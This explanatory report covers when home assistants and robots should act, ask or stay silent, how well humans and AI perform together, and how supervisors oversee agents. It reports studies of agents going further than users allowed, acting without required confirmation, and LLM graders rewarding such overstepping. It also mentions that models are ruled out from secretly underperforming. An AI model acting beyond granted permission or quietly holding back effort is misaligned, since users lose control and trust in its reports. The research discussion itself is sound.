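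The language model writes four possible next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then processes the list as a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each option's letter. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

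Before the robot starts work, its developers collect scenarios for which they know the right answer. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each scenario, they calculate

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right answer,

and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To include the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time, they take the 361st score (90 per cent of 401, rounded up) as the cut-off, q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

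Suppose q is 0.7, so an option needs a probability of at least 30 per cent to stay in. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50 per cent and the metal bowl 35, both stay in and the robot asks which one the person means. If it gives them 90 and 5, the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking. A model that is often confidently wrong will have given low probabilities to many right answers in the 400 scenarios. This raises q, so more options stay in and the robot asks more often. The 90 per cent guarantee therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are poor.

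Tasks with several steps are harder, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by its worst step. In their experiments on simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee has conditions that a home may not meet. The 400 scenarios must resemble the ones the robot will face, so a robot calibrated in tidy kitchens has no guarantee in a messy one. The person must also choose correctly from the options. The success rate is also an average over all situations. A robot that is right 90 per cent of the time could be right about every mug and wrong about every metal bowl, because the method counts all mistakes equally, unlike Horvitz's rule, which weighs them.

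Developers could require a much higher success rate for dangerous actions, but they would need more data. With 400 scenarios, the method can't guarantee a failure rate below one in 401. If developers allowed at most two failures in 1,000, no cut-off would be strict enough, so the robot would keep every option and ask every time. They would need at least 499 scenarios, all about situations like unlocking the door.

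Later research has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer or better questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for the conformal step when training the language model, so that fewer options pass the cut-off. In its experiments, robots asked for help less often than with the alternatives. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's possible actions after software has predicted and described their results. It penalises this model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing a preference the person never stated.

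*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also describes work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of uncertainty. The distinction is useful because asking a question helps only with ambiguity. A resident can tell a robot which bowl they meant, but probably not how to grip a slippery one.

### Recognising that someone wants help

KnowNo starts from a request, whereas a proactive assistant has to estimate whether the person wants help at all. So far, language models have tended to offer help far too often.

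*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell from the previous five minutes of a person's computer activity if they want help. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by students, with a screenshot every second, and divided the recordings into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these events, the person was using a language model, which the researchers took as a sign that they wanted help. To make the test harder, the researchers chose moments without a request that looked much like the moments with one.

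DeepSeek-V3.2 did best of the models that had no special training for this, with 64.4 per cent of its decisions correct. It detected 81 per cent of the moments when people had sought help, but only 61 per cent of its offers came at such moments. GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to reason step by step, detected 99.5 per cent of them, largely because it offered help almost every time. More capable models are now available, and these scores are weak evidence of how well the best of them could do.

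Real use would be harder because people would want help less often than in the test. The published scores imply that people had sought help at about half of the test moments, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 also offered help at about half of the others. If people want help at only one moment in 20, the same error rates would mean that about one offer in 13 was welcome. That estimate is pessimistic, because most moments in a day are easier to judge than the difficult ones in the test. But under the rule, a probability of one in 13 would be too low even for asking about the hall light.

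Training on real behaviour helped more than training on artificial data. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights improved from 57.3 to 74.0 per cent after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1 per cent with the same number of artificial ones. Tang and colleagues found that people use language models in bursts with long gaps between them, a pattern largely missing from artificial data. Their measure of need has a weakness, because someone who opens a chatbot wants an answer but may not have wanted an assistant to interrupt them a minute earlier.

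An assistant may not need a language model to decide when to act. An assistant on a computer might check whether to help every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and most checks should lead to no action. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a much smaller network for these checks. The network works on a graph that links each event to the files, programs and web pages involved, so three edits to the same document are connected without being described in words. A language model runs only after the small network decides that help would be useful.

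On a laptop, the small network took 14 milliseconds per check, compared with 162 for a language model with 0.6 billion weights and 1,157 for one with 8 billion. At 240 checks an hour, the small network needs about three seconds of computing an hour, while the larger language model needs more than four and a half minutes. The small network was also better at identifying when help was needed. Given a random moment that needed help and a random one that didn't, it ranked them in the right order about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for the best language model and 50 per cent for guessing.

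This answers the question in the title for one set of desktop recordings and fairly small language models. It also shows that timing was not the main difficulty. The full system improved the quality of suggestions by an average of 16.7 points on a 100-point scale across 14 language models. Choosing when to offer help added only 3.2 points compared with offering it at every event, while pointing the language model to relevant files instead of random ones added 8.6.

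Horvitz's rule needs accurate probabilities as well as good ranking, because it compares a probability with a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues found that the average gap between the stated probabilities and what happened was about 33 percentage points for the small network and about 60 for the language models. For the hall light, the range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask is only 40 points wide. Some very simple statistical models had smaller gaps but were much worse at ranking.

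### What people thought of unrequested help

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested proactive help away from the desk. Its assistant runs on smart glasses and a phone, with a nearby computer for heavier computation. Low-power sensors for sound, movement and location stay on, and the camera takes frequent pictures only when help seems likely to be useful. The assistant might show the next train time as the wearer approaches a station, or compare prices when they look at a product in a shop.

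Twenty people with an average age of 24, all students or researchers, recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. They then watched their recordings and marked when they would have welcomed help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, which gives an assistant ample time to offer help. Yang and colleagues report up to 27.7 per cent higher timing accuracy and up to 20.5 per cent fewer unnecessary offers than earlier methods.

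The same 20 people then rated the help the system generated from the captured situations. Eighty-five per cent were satisfied and said they would use it in daily life, and 75 per cent didn't find it intrusive. These results are encouraging, but the participants were few and similar to one another, and 90 per cent had never used a proactive assistant before. They judged how well the messages suited situations they had recorded, so their answers can't show whether they would still welcome such messages after wearing the glasses for a month.

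The assistant made some unnecessary offers. It gave one participant price comparisons for cheap everyday goods when they wanted them only for expensive things like phones, and it showed bus times at stops that people were just walking past. When participants corrected it in their own words, unnecessary offers fell by 5.8 per cent. Another test removed the part of the software that held back repeated or badly timed messages. The number of messages nearly doubled but the standard accuracy score hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed a difference that any wearer would notice.

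Several participants disliked the earlier systems asking whether they needed help, and preferred to see the train time straight away. This seems to conflict with *Better to Ask Than Assume*, a 2024 study of voice assistants by Jeesun Oh and colleagues. In their smart home, a hidden person played the assistant so that residents could talk to it freely while it controlled devices and offered help unasked. They favour asking, to protect people's sense of control over their home. The study explored how people and an assistant talk to each other, and didn't measure how often asking gives a better result.

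The rule can reconcile the two findings. Showing an unwanted train time takes about as much attention as asking an unwanted question. If C is no larger than k, (1 − p)C can never exceed k, so asking is never better than acting. The glasses should therefore show the time or stay silent. A voice assistant that turns off the heating or starts playing music changes the room for everyone in it, so C is larger and asking is more often worthwhile.

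### Permission and timing

The rule so far assumes that a wanted action does no harm. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption is often wrong if the person expected to be asked first.

They showed 30 students and professionals a series of scenarios, including logs of an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. In one scenario, a person taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asks before booking a 15-minute review session on the second day, but books a similar one on the fourth day without asking. The slot is free, the session is useful and nothing goes wrong.

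On a five-point scale, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting such preferences to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 points when the agent changed back. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as entirely appropriate. Participants only read about the agent rather than living with it, so real reactions could be stronger or weaker.

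One way to include this in the rule is to add a cost, t, for acting without permission, whether or not the person wants the result:

value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C − t.

Asking is then better than acting when (1 − p)C + t is greater than k. If t alone is greater than k, the assistant should ask even when it is certain of the answer. A person who says "always check with me first" is in effect setting t above k, so the assistant should keep asking even if its predictions improve.

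Participants also cared a great deal about when an agent worked. Only 26.7 per cent of their choices favoured correct help that competed with what they were doing. When the agent did the work overnight, 97.8 per cent of choices favoured accepting it, even though the result needed correcting in the morning. Even when immediate help would have taken ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline, 64.4 per cent preferred to have it later. Besides acting, asking or staying silent, an assistant can therefore prepare something and present it at a better moment. This suits a draft shopping list or a travel plan, but not opening a door for somebody waiting outside.

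Current agents are not good at choosing among these options. Oh and colleagues built a test called Proactivity-Gym, which has ten scenarios, each with three simulated users and lasting seven to ten simulated days. The users differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task, from preparing material to suggesting an action to carrying it out. The researchers tested 23 combinations of a language model with the software that gives it tools and memory.

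Claude Opus 5 scored highest for finding and doing useful work, with 65.1 out of 100. But it went as far as the user wanted in only 52.4 per cent of cases and scheduled work sensibly in 51.7 per cent. The other models went as far as the user wanted in between 39 and 51 per cent of cases and scheduled work sensibly in less than 20 per cent. An agent that picked one of the three levels at random would match the user's preference about a third of the time.

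More reasoning improved the agents' work more than their judgement. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to its highest setting, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its scores for trust levelled off. The language models that graded the agents' trustworthiness tended to give high marks for good work, even to agents that had gone further than the user allowed. They missed much of the behaviour that reduced trust among the human participants, and a company that trained an assistant on these grades could end up rewarding it.

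### What developers write about initiative

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution (January 2026 version) and OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025 version) contain fairly detailed guidance on when to act and when to ask. Both companies revise these documents, so the wording may have changed since then.

The Model Spec's guidance on clarifying requests is close to a verbal version of Horvitz's rule. It says the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. In an ordinary conversation, the model should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions. If a wrong assumption would have serious consequences, it should ask first or at least confirm its plan. Anthropic's constitution gives no such comparison for everyday requests. It says Claude should read them neither too literally nor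 too liberally, and ask when they are truly ambiguous.

The constitution is more specific about long tasks that an agent does alone. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question without halting, or make choices that are visible and easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime. But a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. The household assistant would therefore dim the hall light and mention it later, but wait for an answer before unlocking the door.

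OpenAI puts more weight on agreement in advance. Its Model Spec describes a "scope of autonomy" that sets out which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it has to check with the person. A family could agree that the assistant may control the lights and spend up to £20 on groceries, but must ask before touching a lock. This resembles the thresholds LookOut's users could set for themselves. Agreeing in advance also works better for people with unusual preferences, because the model doesn't have to infer them. But any list made in advance will miss cases such as the double-strength painkiller.

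In these documents, Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the model to stay within the request. Anthropic includes this among the standards of a conscientious professional, who may point out a better course but respects the other person's decision. OpenAI wants the model to do what the person evidently meant without overstepping. An assistant asked to find out why the heating bill is so high could reasonably read the thermostat's records and suggest a lower setting. If the assistant lowered the temperature on its own, it would go beyond the request, even if its calculation was right.

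The companies also agree that an assistant should be open about refusing. Under the constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task and doesn't always have to explain why, but it shouldn't deliberately do weaker work and present it as its best. The Model Spec likewise rules out secretly holding back effort. This openness may matter more than the refusal itself to someone who relies on an assistant, since a quietly incomplete order is as hard to notice as the skipped inhaler.

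These documents describe what the companies intend, though a model can fall short. Proactivity-Gym didn't test compliance with either document, but its results suggest that a household shouldn't rely on a model alone to respect a user's limits. For now, ordinary software should handle the question about the door.

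## Do people and AI perform better together than apart?

In experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. An assistant that asks a person before acting may therefore not make better decisions. The results are more encouraging when the person and machine divide the work or share control of a robot.

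### Augmentation, synergy and Hedges' g

"Better together" can mean two things, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, keep apart:

augmentation: pair > person alone

synergy: pair > the better of person alone and AI alone.

Suppose a gardener can name 70 per cent of the weeds in a flower bed, an app can name 90 per cent, and the gardener using the app can name 80 per cent. This is augmentation, because the app improved the gardener's score, but it isn't synergy, because the gardener would have done better by accepting every answer the app gave. Augmentation is enough for a company to claim that its assistant helps people, but a household deciding whether to check the assistant's choices needs to know whether person and assistant together do better than the assistant alone.

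Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of seven. To average them, researchers convert each result to Hedges' g:

g = (pair's average − baseline's average) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction.

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. If people sorting household waste get 70 per cent right alone and 75 per cent with AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5. The correction matters little except in very small experiments; with 40 participants, it lowers g by about 2 per cent. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A drawback is that the same g can represent a difference of five points in one experiment and one point in another where people's scores vary less.

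### A meta-analysis that updates itself

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents do nearly all the work of a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. To qualify, a paper had to be a peer-reviewed experiment in English that measured how well people performed a task alone and with generative AI. The search started in June 2026 with 1,759 papers from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. An agent followed the citations to and from every paper that qualified, and repeats this search on a schedule. By 26 October it had found 15,495 papers. A screening agent kept 2,403 of them after reading the titles and abstracts. Another agent looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

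The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent, running on a model from a different company, checked its own 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions, and the full-text disagreements were over papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but even with no errors in a sample of 30, as many as 10 per cent of all the papers could contain one. The audit is also weak evidence about missed studies, because a random 30 would include only about 25 of the 13,000 papers that the screening agent rejected.

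| | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair against person alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair against the better of the two | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Variation beyond chance in the second comparison | 97.7% | 93.8% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. In the waste-sorting example, a g of −0.35 would put the pair 3.5 points below whichever of the two did better alone.

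The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 54 experiments also measured the AI alone. Over 90 per cent of the effect sizes therefore can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have done without help. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The baseline may also exaggerate the loss slightly, because the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be an overestimate. The figure of 0.53 may be somewhat too high as well. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results.

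The last row of the table gives I², the share of the variation between results that chance differences between samples can't explain. It is over 90 per cent, so the averages are poor forecasts for any particular pairing. Results ranged from large losses to large gains.

The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that these mostly predate the most capable language models, so the loss might have been limited to older and simpler systems. AutoAnalysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, which largely answers that objection. However, because peer review takes time, many of the models in those studies are probably well behind those on sale now. Better models could help people more, but they also perform better alone, which makes it harder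 for a person and an AI together to beat them.

### Why a pair can do worse than the AI

Suppose an assistant and a resident both judge whether incoming messages are scams. The assistant is right 90 per cent of the time and the resident 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Resident right | Resident wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 72% | 18% |
| **Assistant wrong** | 8% | 2% |

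They disagree about 26 per cent of the messages. If they go with their shared answer whenever they agree, and s is the share of disagreements in which they pick the right side, then

pair's accuracy = 72% + 26% × s.

The pair beats the assistant's 90 per cent only if s is more than 18 ÷ 26, or about 69 per cent. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 85 per cent, which is better than the resident alone but worse than the assistant alone. Any s between about 31 and 69 per cent produces augmentation without synergy, the pattern found in both meta-analyses.

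A resident who always gives way to the assistant will be right as often as the assistant is. To do better, the resident has to overrule it in the right cases. In every 100 messages, there are eight where only the resident is right and 18 where only the assistant is. A resident who overrules the assistant in six of the eight, but also in seven of the 18, catches most of its correctable mistakes but still scores one percentage point lower than by always giving way.

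Assuming that the resident and the assistant make mistakes independently is optimistic. If the resident also misjudged every message that the assistant misjudged, they would disagree about only 10 per cent of messages. The assistant would be right in every disagreement, so the resident could never improve on its judgements.

In an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, described in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. Participants saw an AI's prediction and sometimes a description of how accurate it was on similar cases. The AI was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together reached 69 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, people settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but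 needed to settle 69 per cent correctly to match the AI alone. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying birds, but people alone managed 81 per cent and the two together reached 90 per cent.

The 2024 analysis found the same split across all its experiments. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People's tendency to favour their own answer may also contribute, since it does less harm when that answer is usually right.

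AutoAnalysis is less encouraging about people who outperform the AI. In their case, augmentation and synergy both compare the pair with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that pairs outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Experts may therefore gain less from generative AI than expected from the 2024 figures.

The results also depended on the type of task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse together than apart on decisions, where people chose among set options or gave a number (g = −0.27). They did slightly better together on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), although with only 34 effect sizes the true effect could be zero. Unlike a yes-or-no decision, writing has parts that a person can hand over, such as routine passages.

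Doctors working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on diagnostic reasoning by itself, while doctors scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. The difference between the doctors' scores could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, in radiology, doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Other people accept wrong predictions too readily, which is called automation bias, and both habits lower scores.

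### Dividing the work

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. That is close to level 4 of the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one option. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence about people who judge an AI's suggestions, but weak evidence about partners who hand tasks to each other.

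| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapists correct the AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then makes the assessment (Lee and colleagues, 2021) | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| The AI classifies some images and passes the rest to a person (Hemmer and colleagues, 2023) | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafts a summary and a person edits it (Lai and colleagues, 2022) | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

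Two of the three achieved synergy even though the AI was the stronger partner, a situation in which pairs usually did worse than the AI alone. The average gain was 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain. Dividing the work can also fail. For example, people wrote better summaries from scratch than by editing the AI's drafts.

In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI learned to estimate both its chance of classifying each image correctly and the person's. It classified the image itself if its chance was higher and otherwise gave it to the person. This avoids the problem with the scam messages, because the person and the AI never have to settle a disagreement. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of such experiments, this arrangement improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew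 the AI was assigning the work.

People and AI can perform better together than apart when each task goes to whichever does it better. Suppose a household robot sorts recycling that is half bottles and half mixed packaging. It sorts 95 per cent of the bottles correctly but only 60 per cent of the packaging, while a resident gets 80 per cent of both right. Alone, the robot averages 77.5 per cent and the resident 80. If the robot sorts the bottles and the resident sorts the packaging, they average 87.5 per cent, and the resident sorts only half the items.

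A more accurate robot could make a worse partner. One that scored 85 per cent on bottles and 75 on packaging would average 80 alone, but the same division of work would then give only 82.5. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) cites research showing that the AI that is most accurate alone doesn't always produce the best team. In the paper's model, a person decides what to hand over by comparing her own expected performance with the machine's across all the cases that look alike to her. If the resident doesn't know that the original robot is weaker on packaging, she compares its overall average of 77.5 with her own 80 and sorts everything herself.

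People may also hand work to an AI for reasons unrelated to its skill. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) suggests that people may delegate more readily to an AI than to a colleague because they have no relationship with it to protect. That would improve results on tasks the AI does well and worsen them on the rest.

AutoAnalysis has more evidence on divided work than the 2024 paper, and links dividing the work to greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). It also links AI explanations to greater augmentation, whereas the 2024 paper found no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses. They tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, and a dozen such tests would produce at least one false positive almost half the time. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others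 in their tasks or participants. The arithmetic in the recycling example is a better reason than the p-values to expect a benefit from dividing the work.

### Sharing control of a robot

Robots provide some of the clearest examples of synergy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let people correct a robot arm while it was moving. The arm ran π0.5, the model that Physical Intelligence had tested in unfamiliar homes, and a person watching through a webcam could steer it with a game controller. Whenever the person did so, the software combined the two commands:

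movement = α × model's movement + (1 − α) × person's movement.

With "takeover", α falls to 0 as soon as the person steers. An equal blend keeps α at 0.5. A third method sets α close to 1 when both commands point the same way and close to 0 when they point in opposite directions. Thirteen people used the real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

| Control | Success | Time under human control | Workload (0 to 100) |
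|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 64.3% | 45% | 38.5 |
| Blend that depends on agreement | 67.2% | 43% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 44% | 36.2 |

All three methods did far better than either the model or the person alone. This is probably because the person can see the arm heading for the wrong cup in time to redirect it, so they know when to overrule the model, whereas a scam message gives no such sign.

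The conditions favoured sharing control, because the model was very poor at these tasks and the participants had only three minutes to practise. In a simulation, the equal blend did no better than a person alone, probably because one task required steering against the model. On three other tasks, an expert in the same room as the robot succeeded every time without the model, so sharing control could not improve accuracy. But it could still save an expert time. In a set of simulated tasks, an expert working alone took 46 seconds and succeeded in 98.8 per cent of attempts. With the model, the expert took only 11 to 13 seconds and succeeded in 93 to 97 per cent.

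Synergy is also possible when the model is strong. In a simulated kitchen, π0.5 alone completed 19 of 30 sequences of five tasks. With an expert steering for 14 per cent of the steps, it completed 23. The difference is only four sequences, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

Small studies of assistive robots in homes had similar results. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot that a person with paralysed limbs controls through electrical signals from the muscles. By the last day, the user completed a cup task faster with help lining up the robot than with full manual control, and the workload was similar. When the user had a close view of the task, manual control was sometimes just as fast. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), an operator gave a four-legged robot instructions such as "Go to the trash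 can", and it completed 13 of 15 runs of household tasks without physical intervention. The operator could have finished the two failed runs manually.

### What the averages leave out

These robot experiments partly answer the objection that most research uses short tasks on a screen. They show that working together can improve results on physical tasks, but these tasks were also short, and none of the studies followed a household for months. The meta-analyses also require a score for the person working alone. For someone who can't lift a cup, that score is close to zero, and the useful comparison is with a carer or with going without help.

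Accuracy also doesn't account for time. AutoAnalysis includes experiments that measured speed, but it pools them with the rest, so the combined result doesn't show how much time a gain in accuracy takes. If a resident spends 20 seconds on each message and raises the pair's accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent, each extra correct judgement takes about 33 minutes. The assistant's judgement alone may be worth relying on for advertisements, but not for a message that asks for bank details.

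A person and an assistant working together can cause less harm than the assistant alone, even if they make more mistakes. For example, an assistant alone might make 100 mistakes in 1,000 medicine orders, five of them dangerous, while the assistant and a person together might make 150, one of them dangerous. If a dangerous mistake counts as much as 100 minor ones, the assistant alone has a harm score of 595 and the pair has a score of 249. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this argument for fields such as radiology, but it holds only if the person catches the dangerous mistakes.

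People can't reliably tell from experience whether AI is improving their performance. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved since, but people may still misjudge their effect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in the result, although its measured quality was no better. Judging by its statistics, the study had only about 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in quality.

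People may also want to do some tasks themselves, even if an AI would do them better. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would hand over. In 15 per cent of answers they wanted the AI to do everything, and in 16 per cent they wanted it to do nothing. Household tasks averaged close to "a moderate amount". People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to hand over less, even after allowing for their trust in the AI. Participants trusted a team of a person and an AI slightly more than an AI alone, but no more than a human worker. Most considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, so the wider public may be more reluctant to hand tasks over.

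Zhou and colleagues saw the same wish for control in a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, whom they studied at home and who had long experience of controlling robots. Sharing control with the robot cut the time he took with the real arm by 15.5 per cent, and he succeeded just as often. But he found it more work than steering alone and ranked full manual control first, so a robot built for him should let him switch the help off.

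## Do people who supervise an assistant catch its errors?

Supervisors miss many of a machine's errors, even when the machine stops and asks them to check. In one test of a software agent, people approved about six out of seven clearly dangerous commands. Psychologists who studied people in control rooms and cockpits had predicted this kind of failure decades earlier.

### What automation leaves to people

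In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more its human operator may matter. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the rest. Operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both jobs harder.

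Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Experts who have spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like novices when they take over. People also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

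Suppose an agent has kept a family's medicines stocked for three years, and one morning it can't log in to the pharmacy's new website. The inhaler runs out that day, and a parent has to find out which prescriptions are due and how to request them, all of which they knew three years ago. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a parent who reads the agent's error message on the bus has no such preparation.

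Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience of running them by hand, which the first supervisors had and still drew on. Similarly, a teenager who grows up with the medicine agent may never have ordered a repeat prescription themselves.

Watching for errors is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

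A more basic problem is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A resident can tell that the bedroom is cold, but not whether the heating agent warmed it during the cheapest hours. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the agent switches on a second radiator whenever the first gives too little heat, the room stays at 20 degrees and nobody notices that the first is failing until the second can't make up the difference.

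Even people who are paying attention can miss an assistant's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Someone might give a child two tablets because the assistant said so, even though the dose on the packet in their hand is one. Or they might not check whether two medicines are safe together because the assistant gave no warning. Inattentive people need fewer things to look at, but that won't give someone who defers too readily a reason to trust the packet over the assistant, which is what they need.

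### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports much of Bainbridge's argument. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only diagnoses a fault and one that also recommends a repair. The researchers ranked each experiment's systems from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (results always get worse with more automation) to 1 (they always get better).

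| Measure | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results when the system worked normally and worse results after it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the family, that is the step from a cabinet that forecasts when the tablets will run out to an agent that decides what to order.

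Tau is based on ranks, so it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Only about half of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their results varied widely. These experiments also tested breakdowns in which the person had to take back the whole task, which is different from spotting one wrong order among many correct ones.

Researchers dispute whether the effect also appears in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so the 18 experiments are a poor guide to designing them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that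 the simulator study didn't properly test the effect. Even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, their result offers only limited reassurance about homes, because their participants were trained experts and most residents have no training in supervising automation.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Programmers were the first large group to supervise agents built on language models, so the best field data come from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on users' computers. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval.

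Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence that experienced users catch errors. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left the agent alone in more than 90 per cent of turns.

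Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupted for the same reasons as everyone else, they corrected or informed the agent in about three turns out of 100. Nobody knows how many turns contained mistakes, so nobody can calculate what share these users caught.

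The experienced users may also be unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and ends in early 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such heavy users may have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder work.

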